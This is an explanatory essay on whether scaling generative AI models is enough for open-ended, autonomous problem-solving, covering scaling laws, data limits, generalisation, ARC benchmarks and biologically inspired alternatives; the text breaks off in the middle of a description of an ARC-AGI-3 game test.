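# Whether scaling generative models is enough for open-ended, autonomous problem-solving, and the biological alternatives

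## What is in dispute and who argues what

Generative models are computer programs that learn from many examples to produce similar data, such as text, images or video. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on them. Since about 2020 their makers have improved them mainly by scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computing power while changing little in the method. Some researchers expect scaling to produce machines that can solve problems nobody prepared them for and work without supervision. Others think something more is needed, and some of them look for it in living things, which explore out of curiosity, repair themselves and keep learning throughout their lives.

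### How the models learn

The best-known generative models are large language models, which work on text. Such a model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out more or less random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives passages written mostly by people and has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next line of a proof requires more than knowledge of word order, so the network learns a good deal about proofs, although the text it is trained to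 predict has always been written already.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from its own attempts instead of copying text. An evaluator scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a software test, a human rater or the physical world. For a programming exercise, a model in pretraining sees a person's solution and learns to predict it token by token. In reinforcement learning, it might write 64 solutions of its own, and training then favours those that pass the tests, even one that no programmer would have thought of. If all 64 fail, there is nothing to favour, which is one reason AI companies pretrain models before using reinforcement learning.

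An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal, which need not be its own. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a program, often called a harness. The harness carries out the commands the model writes, such as running code or searching for a page, feeds the results back to the model as text, and repeats until the task is over. A coding agent working on someone else's bug report has autonomy in how it does the task but not in choosing the goal.

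### Two claims under one slogan

"Scaling is enough" can mean two quite different things.

The imitation claim is that a large enough model, trained to predict enough recorded data, will become generally capable. DeepMind researchers came close to making this claim in 2022, when they described Gato, a single network that learned by imitation from text, images and the recorded behaviour of other agents in games and robotics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agents, quotes their conclusion that a broadly capable and adaptable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters".

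The combined claim is that generative models will achieve open-ended, autonomous problem-solving together with reinforcement learning, tools and search (generating many candidate answers and keeping the best), if all of these grow. The word "scaling" alone does not show which claim a writer means. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts extra computing when the model answers as part of scaling. *Position* contrasts agentic systems with "monolithic scaling" of one model, which it describes as having shrinking returns. The two papers therefore differ on whether a language model with tools and extra computing time is an example of scaling or an alternative to it.

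The two claims also depend on different evidence. A sound argument that a copy of human writing cannot surpass human writing would weaken the imitation claim, but it would do little to weaken the case for a system that learned from a proof checker. Likewise, when an agent trained by reinforcement learning solves a hard problem, that should not count as evidence that imitation is enough. A fair amount of the public dispute consists of critics refuting the imitation claim when their opponents hold the combined one.

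*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether scaling will keep working from the question of whether it would be enough if it did. The goal in most of this literature is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that the first question may be the more pressing, since money, technology and natural resources would all have to grow by many more orders of magnitude for scaling to continue.

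### A yardstick from biology

AGI is a poor standard for comparing machines with organisms because it is based on humans. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) propose a standard that also applies to tadpoles. Giovanni Pezzulo is a cognitive scientist in Rome, and Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies. They start from a definition attributed to the psychologist William James, that intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it.

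In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James illustrated the idea by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn towards a magnet will press for ever against a card placed in between, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Romeo's end is fixed, but his path, unlike that of the filings, can change. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a thirsty person, who can get water from a refrigerator, a waiter or a river and, if stranded on an island, may light a fire to attract a ship.

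From there they build three axes, on which a system may in principle stand high or low separately.

Flexibility, which is James's idea more or less unchanged, is the ability to reach a goal by new means when the familiar ones fail, including in situations that differ in kind from any met before ("out of distribution" in machine learning). The most striking example is a tadpole whose eyes were moved to its tail by experimenters. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the animal could still learn from what it saw, without any further evolution to prepare it.

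Scalability is a system's capacity to keep taking on entirely new problems and goals. It is unrelated to scaling in the sense of making models bigger. Pezzulo and Levin measure it by what they call the cognitive light cone, the extent in space and time of the largest goals a system can pursue. For example, a human can work to steady food prices in the next century, while a bacterium tracks the sugar around it.

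Autonomy is the degree to which a system generates and keeps its own goals and maintains the conditions it needs to exist. A bacterium has high autonomy but low scalability. Pezzulo and Levin think systems based on generative AI may be very flexible, but only within tasks, data and rewards that people supply.

The axes partly overlap. New goals count towards scalability and self-set goals towards autonomy, so a system that invents a goal moves along both. The axes also have no units. Pezzulo and Levin propose experiments for placing organisms and machines on them, such as disturbing the system, changing its conditions and studying how it fails, but they report no placements. The scheme is still useful because it treats each ability separately, so a high score on one isn't mistaken for a high score on the others.

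How did organisms come to score so well? Pezzulo and Levin distil five design principles from biology:

- Living things are autonomous from the start, and act, learn and choose goals before they have any advanced skill.
- Bodies and minds grow by self-assembly out of parts that are themselves active problem-solvers, such as cells.
- Organisms continuously rebuild their bodies, memories and models of the world, and adapt by doing so.
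- They exploit the limits that physics and the body impose, such as scarce energy or the mechanics of a leg, instead of merely putting up with them.
- Signals pass constantly among the parts at every level, so that a goal belonging to the whole can steer parts that know nothing of it.

They admit that the list is neither complete nor uniform. Their complaint against current AI is that it has learned passively, from data that people selected and with rewards that people shaped. Their more important concession is that this is now changing "rapidly", as developers bring in self-play (learning by competing against oneself), curiosity, training on staged sequences of tasks, and harnesses that run with less human direction. The contrast between passive machines and active organisms is less sharp than it was a few years ago, and some of what they recommend overlaps with what believers in the combined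 claim are already doing.

### Who holds which position

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the most prominent optimists. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he predicted that models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the world is already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. Both men predict results but say little about how models will achieve them. Their companies use reinforcement learning heavily, so it would be unfair to attribute the imitation claim to either man.

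Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the same gathering that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, and gave even odds of reaching it within the decade. He defines AGI as a system that can match everything human minds can do, including the work of the best scientists and artists. He would add to present systems rather than discard them, and thinks "one or two more breakthroughs" may be needed. The gaps he named are learning from a few examples, learning continually, and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

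Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field is now returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, wants a different architecture. He left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs. At Davos, he argued that language is the easy part, since models pass the bar exam but there are still no household robots. In his view, the models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will follow from an action, and he plans to learn one largely from video. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument, made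 in Paris in July 2026, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

Richard Sutton objects to how the models are trained. Sutton, another Turing Award winner, helped found modern reinforcement learning, which the optimists have added to their models. Those models train once and then stay largely frozen, but Sutton holds that experience at run time both produces and maintains intelligence. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that his new company, Oak Lab, aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. It also quotes his view that current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas", not more tweaks.

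Pezzulo and Levin differ most from current practice, since they look for intelligence in cells and tissues that existed long before brains, but they draw the mildest conclusion. They observe that the flexibility and scalability of organisms remain "largely unparalleled" in AI and suggest what engineers might borrow, without offering proof that scaling must fail.

Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis run companies that sell large models. LeCun has raised a reported $1 billion to pursue an alternative to them, Sutton has a start-up, and Levin's laboratory receives research money from a company that hopes to work in biologically inspired AI.

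Automating AI research could make it harder to say which side is right. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that those companies believe they could be close to doing so. If the companies are right and a scaled-up model finds the breakthrough that Hassabis is waiting for, both sides could claim to have won, because scaling would have led to the breakthrough but would not have been enough without it.

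### "The Bitter Lesson"

Both sides claim support from Sutton's short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson." Sutton observes that researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. He argues that this holds the work back in the long run, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and general methods that can use more of it overtake hand-crafted ones. He names two such methods, search and learning. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human strategy. Some twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go. Speech recognition and computer vision changed in a similar way, as statistical learning displaced rules about vowels and edges.

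Scaling optimists see large language models as the best example yet of the lesson in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", because nobody wrote a grammar into them and they improved as computing power grew. Sutton argues that although pretraining uses a great deal of computation, it absorbs human knowledge from a finite supply of writing, while an agent that acts can always generate more experience. He ends the essay by asking for agents that can discover as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have discovered. On that reading, language models are another, very large attempt to build in what people already know.

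The essay also poses a problem for the biological camp. Five principles drawn from the study of organisms look rather like the insight into how minds work that Sutton warned researchers not to build in. Pezzulo and Levin could reply that, in their account, evolution passes on general learning strategies rather than fixed solutions, which is close to what Sutton recommends. Self-assembly or bodily constraints would count as general methods in this sense if they keep improving as computing power grows. The essay cannot settle whether they will, because it generalises from a handful of cases and does not identify which general method will succeed next.

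### What researchers thought in early 2025

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure that critics quote most often, which is that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research, which also drew on the views of a 24-member panel. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%.

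The 76% is a clear majority, but probably of a self-selected part of the 475 respondents, who chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. Those who answered on reasoning also leaned towards symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic; 61.8% of them thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half symbolic AI. The phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning and search were meant to be scaled up too. Respondents could therefore have given the same answer whether they rejected the imitation claim, the combined claim or both.

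Company leaders were saying the opposite in the same months. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported two explanations. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt suspected that the claims were marketing, because firms have made huge investments that have to pay off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested that people who believe in current techniques go to work at the companies that pursue them. If so, this self-selection will bias a poll of mostly academics towards doubt and a poll of company staff towards confidence.

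The survey is now dated, and nobody appears to have repeated its question on a similar scale. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers, but they did so in June and July 2024 and asked mainly about risks and benefits. The closest thing to an update comes from a 12-member expert panel for Stanford's long-running study of AI, whose November 2026 findings Constantin (2026) summarises in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel found that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is running short and computing for the largest models costs too much. It expects progress to come next from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Its findings are not fully independent of the AAAI panel's, since its chair, Michael Wooldridge, sat on both panels. They count against simply making models bigger, but not much against the combined claim,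 which also proposes scaling the time models have to reason.

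## How scaling works and what limits its data

People believe in scaling because a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers give it more parameters and more text. Developers can fit that curve to results from small, cheap models before they pay to train a large one.

### The scaling law

The best-known version of the curve comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted their results with one formula:

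L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the penalty −log p averaged over all the tokens in a text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The term A/N^a is the error from having too small a network, and B/D^b is the error from training on too little text. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. For example, many names could follow "She named the cat", and no amount of training reveals which one the author chose. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) identifies E with this uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known.

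In 2022, Hoffmann's team published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values are now outdated, but they show how the returns diminish. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each row below requires a hundred times as many as the one above it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.183 | 0.311 | 2.18 |
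| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.25, the second by 0.12 and the third by 0.06. Researchers often convert the loss, L, into perplexity, e^L, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. Perplexity falls from 8.9 to 5.8 over the four rows, and the floor is 5.4.

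Developers can also use the formula to decide how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. If N × D is fixed and the exponents a and b are close, the loss is lowest at a nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters, about 20 to 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier flagships such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, so they were much too big for their training data. Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run.

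The formula's constants have held up less well than its guidance on the ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, put A at 482 instead of 406.4. That difference was within the margin of error, but the constants taken together differed from the originals by far more than chance would explain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to other data points from the original experiments and got a floor of 1.87 and exponents of 0.35. With these values, a shortage of data raises the loss less than it does in the table. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concluded that the original guidance on the ratio still holds after such corrections. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the loss of much larger runs poorly, and that its predictions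 get worse the further it extrapolates.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that developers' effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, the product of better hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that pace, moving down one row of the table takes two years, and each row brings half the improvement of the last. Whether that counts as slowing down depends on how much a small drop in loss improves a model's abilities, which the formula doesn't measure. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open anything from linear to exponential growth in ability.

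### Why predicting text might be enough

The optimists' main argument is that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a recent version in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He holds that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data.

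Predicting text better is exactly equivalent to compressing it more. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*), so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The sum over all tokens is the length of the shortest file from which someone with the same model could recover the text, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the file.

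In the sentence "Dropped from 20 metres, the stone landed after 2.0 seconds," a model that can predict only that a small number comes next might spread its probability evenly over twenty values, for a penalty of about 3.0. A model that can calculate the fall time from the height could put 90% on the right value, for a penalty of 0.1. Memorising the answers wouldn't work, because there are too many possible heights, and a rule takes up far less room in the network than a list. The next move in a chess game is likewise easier to predict with a representation of the board, and an angry customer's next email with some idea of what the customer wants. Physical, social and mental processes all shape text. According to this argument, if the loss gets low enough, the network has to represent those processes, because no simpler method would predict the text as well.

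This argument seems sound for perfect prediction, but real training stops well short of that, and what a network learns depends on how much each regularity lowers the average loss. If one token in ten million is the fall time of a stone, and learning the physics lowers the loss on that token by 3, the average loss falls by only 0.0000003. Learning spelling and common phrases lowers it much more. Many different processes could also have produced the same text. A published proof doesn't record the failed attempts behind it, so a model could learn what finished proofs look like without learning how to find one.

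Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve the order of their inputs, with errors that differ by at most 2. The proof does not link compression to intelligence. The evidence Pass cites for that link is empirical, a strong correlation between how well models compress and how well they score on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

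### What a lower loss leaves open

OpenAI has published the best evidence on how loss relates to ability. In November 2026 Pachocki released the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. They were measured after pretraining, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. These losses are below 1, far under the floor in the formula above, because code is more predictable than prose and the text is split into tokens differently.

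*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The two models differed in many other ways that were obvious to users.

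Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a pioneer of scaling laws, replied to Pachocki in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss measures only how well the raw model compresses text, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds later. The figures below compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall ability, as tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post.

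| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 predicts almost exactly as well as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores lower in ability.

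Reinforcement learning isn't the only reason loss is a poor guide to capability. Loss is an average, which can hide a lot about what a model can do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Abilities can also appear abruptly while loss improves slowly. If a task takes 20 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts, while a model at 99% finishes 82%.

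Average loss per token also depends on how text is split into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is one token, its loss is 2.8. If it is split into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the average loss is 1.4 per token, although the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this makes a naive comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic misleading, since Anthropic uses many more tokens per word.

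Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Researchers can forecast the loss fairly well over a limited range, but they can't say in advance which capabilities a lower loss will bring.

The fast fall in 2026 still matters, because critics had said that pretraining was exhausted. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the fall as proof that it isn't. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that two years of ordinary research then took effect at once. If so, the fall need not mark a new era of progress, and it should slow once the backlog is used up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, and newer models do train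 on more code, which is what the test consists of.

Broad indices of ability show no matching acceleration, according to a METR research note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The note's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

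Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. It compares 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the pace did not depend on better prediction. The choice of test text made little difference, which partly answers the worry about code. The sample is small, and closed models may behave differently, but the estimate fits badly with the imitation claim, which implies that nearly all progress should come from better prediction.

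### Scaling practice and thinking time

The other half comes largely from two newer kinds of scaling. Developers can use more computing power for reinforcement learning, or they can let the finished model use more on each question.

Reinforcement learning produces a different curve from pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured it using more than 400,000 processor-hours. Scores followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling that longer training did not exceed. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while many only changed how quickly training approached it. With a stable method, the team could forecast the result of a 100,000-processor-hour run from its early part. This makes reinforcement learning predictable in much the way pretraining is, but the forecast holds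 only for a given model, method and set of problems. Whether the ceiling reflects abilities the model already had is a separate question, which bears on whether this training can lead to discovery.

Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. A model may write 10,000 tokens to produce a solution, and a pass-or-fail grade on that solution provides at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining corrects the model's prediction of every token.

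Even so, the effect on ability has been large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the growth rate of its index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. The timing alone would be weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speedup. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, observes that the 2024 speedup was specific to OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in late 2025. The evidence is much stronger if each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. Another possible explanation for the later speedup is that Anthropic's own models had begun to help its engineers.

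A model can use thinking time to write a longer chain of reasoning, in which later steps correct earlier ones, or to make many independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5% and k = 100, that is 99.4%.

A user receives only one answer, so the system has to choose among its attempts. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026), a review of scaling results, found that studies repeatedly count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, even when the system could not have picked it out. Some also let the system use the answer key, or leave out the cost of training the component that chooses. When a software test can identify a correct attempt, the gain is real. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reported that the share of software bugs with at least one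 correct fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Without an automatic check, choosing the most common answer stopped helping after a few hundred attempts. If the right answer turns up in 5% of attempts and a particular wrong one in 10%, for example, more attempts only make the system more likely to choose the wrong one.

A harder limit, which Majumdar proves, is that no model of any size can get more information about the right output than its input contains. Reasoning for longer does not change the input. A diagnosis that depends on a blood test will stay uncertain until someone runs the test, though an agent that can order the test escapes the limit. In formal mathematics, the input already contains everything the proof needs, which may partly explain why these methods have done so well there.

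### How much text is left

Pretraining needs human-written text, and estimates of how much exists differ by more than a factor of ten. LeCun says a typical large model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he describes as almost all the public text on the internet. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. The estimates probably differ because they include different amounts of the web as worth training on.

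The limited supply of text may matter less than it seems. In Hoffmann's formula, going from 20 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the error from data by 0.04, or by only 0.02 with the refitted constants, so the benefit of more text shrinks before the supply runs out. Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but further repetition helped less and less and eventually not at all.

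The obvious remedy is synthetic data, text written by models. A model cannot simply train on everything it writes, however. Suppose it samples texts from its own probabilities and trains on all of them. Averaged over everything it might have written, the adjustments cancel exactly. In symbols, with p(x) for the probability of a text x and ∇ for the direction that changes the parameters:

Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

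When a model trains on its own output, the adjustments to its parameters cancel out on average, because its probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. With a finite sample they don't cancel perfectly, but the remainder is noise, and over many rounds rare words and ideas tend to drop out.

Synthetic data helps when something outside the model adds information, such as a proof checker that rejects bad proofs, a software test, or a stronger model that supplies the text. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, therefore suggests that training on self-generated interaction, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage "relatively smoothly". That seems likely for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check and there is no obvious limit to the supply of problems. It is less clear for history or medicine, where checking an answer may take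 years. Data of this kind is experience in Sutton's sense, so relying on it means giving up the imitation claim in favour of the combined one.

### What a child takes in

LeCun's objection to training on text alone predates the data shortage and does not depend on it. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his comparison of a language model with a four-year-old child. The largest models are trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and at 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves has taken in about 115 terabytes. Because the child has received about as much data through sight alone as the models get from text, LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

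Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, even though the arithmetic is right. A child who looks at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns very little. Measured by compression, a token at a loss of 1.8 holds about 2.6 bits rather than 24, so 20 trillion tokens shrink from 60 terabytes to about 6.5. The visual stream would hold less than that only if it compressed by more than about eighteen times. Ordinary video compresses much more than that because each frame resembles the last. The optic nerve's signal differs from ordinary video because the retina has already compressed the output of some 100 million light-sensitive cells into about a million fibres, but a good deal of repetition over time surely remains. LeCun's side can reasonably reply that redundancy is structure, and that a learner needs a cup to look much the same from one moment to the next in order to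 find out that cups persist.

Blind children are a bigger problem for the argument, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes and still learn to talk, reason and find their way about. So the quantity of visual data cannot be what makes human intelligence possible. Blind children do have touch, hearing and a body to explore with, so a weaker version of LeCun's claim could still be true, that some contact with the physical world is necessary and sight is one way to get it. That version doesn't depend on the number of terabytes. It is also a weaker objection to current systems than to text-only models, since many current systems also train on images and video.

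The comparison reverses when data is counted in words instead of bytes. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed roughly 200,000 times as much. Under Hoffmann's formula, even an infinitely large network could not get below a perplexity of about 58 after one pass through 100 million tokens, which is ten times the floor.

Researchers have tested how much of this gap better methods can close. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track, much of it speech to children and other simple language. On the contest's own tests, which cover only grammar and basic language understanding, the best entries in the first round beat models trained on trillions of words. They did this by changing the network and training on the same text many times, so the formula's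 figure applies to one way of training, not to learning in general. Attempts to imitate childhood more directly, by ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly failed.

The second round, in 2024, also bears on LeCun's argument. Its organisers added a track in which models could learn from images together with text, and no entry beat the baseline models they had supplied. This doesn't support the idea that adding sight is enough to make a model learn language from fewer words, though the evidence is weak because captioned pictures provide much less than a child's experience does. The organisers also found that entries which used more computing power tended to score higher with the same amount of text, so scaling computation still helped when models had only about as many words as a child learns from.

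Defenders of large models sometimes argue, with some justification, that pretraining has to make up for hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well as for childhood. But the human genome is too small to store the equivalent of 20 trillion tokens of facts. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, which is less than a gigabyte, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. It could store a very good way of learning, which is what Pezzulo and Levin think evolution passes on, but training on more text is not an obvious way to produce one.

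## Generalisation beyond the training data

A scaling curve shows how well a model predicts text similar to its training data. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise far worse than people is instead about how models perform on cases unlike any in that data.

Between −1 and 1, the formula x − x³/6 matches the sine function to within 0.009, so a test drawn from that range would hardly distinguish them. At x = 6, the sine is about −0.28 and the formula gives −30. A model that had learned the formula would seem to have learned the sine function until someone tested it outside the original range.

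It is hard even to tell what lies beyond a large language model's training data. A high exam score may mean that the model can reason about the subject, or that its training text contained the question or something close to it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised networks for tables, graphs, proteins and other structured data. Where researchers had tested this directly, the apparent equality between the two kinds of model came from test questions in the training data, information that only one of the models received, or computation by outside tools. One experiment in the review changed only how the text described a graph, keeping the graph, task and model the same. Accuracy moved by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task, although a model that understood the graph should give much the same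 answers. Rezaee screened the papers alone, and the review mostly covers data that text represents badly, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way round this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. A chess program may beat every human and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", the skill a system gains on new tasks relative to what it knew and experienced beforehand. Without its weights, his formula is roughly:

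intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the training examples do not provide. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after five hundred, they are equally skilled, but by this definition the one who needed five hands is more intelligent.

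Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would produce the solution. No procedure can calculate those lengths in general, so nobody can score a system with the formula. He instead made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, now runs the tests.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a grid without a partner. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid with every cell correct. In one public puzzle, green lines run across a black background. In the "after" grids, every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow and nothing else has changed. The examples show that green cells touching only at their corners still close a loop. Most people see the rule quickly, although it is new to them. The puzzles rely on basic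 ideas such as objects, counting and inside versus outside, so facts learned from text should be little help.

### From 3% to 95.8%, and from puzzles to games

For years ARC seemed to support the critics, because scores on the original puzzles stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles. Reasoning models then began to solve them, but did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that combines several rules in one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the original puzzles and 3% on the new ones. The paper treats any score under 5% as probable noise.

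ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games on a 64 × 64 grid. ARC Prize wanted them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize keeps for its own tests of commercial models, and 55 for a competition.

Players of ARC-AGI-3 games receive no instructions or stated goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees only coloured cells and has to press keys to find out which of them it controls, which are walls and what counts as winning. Guards add combat rules, and a route past a patrol may be safe on one turn but not the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model handled the game in a special test that allowed it to write programs. The model first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added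 others for combat and patrols, and one more to check its predictions against what happened.

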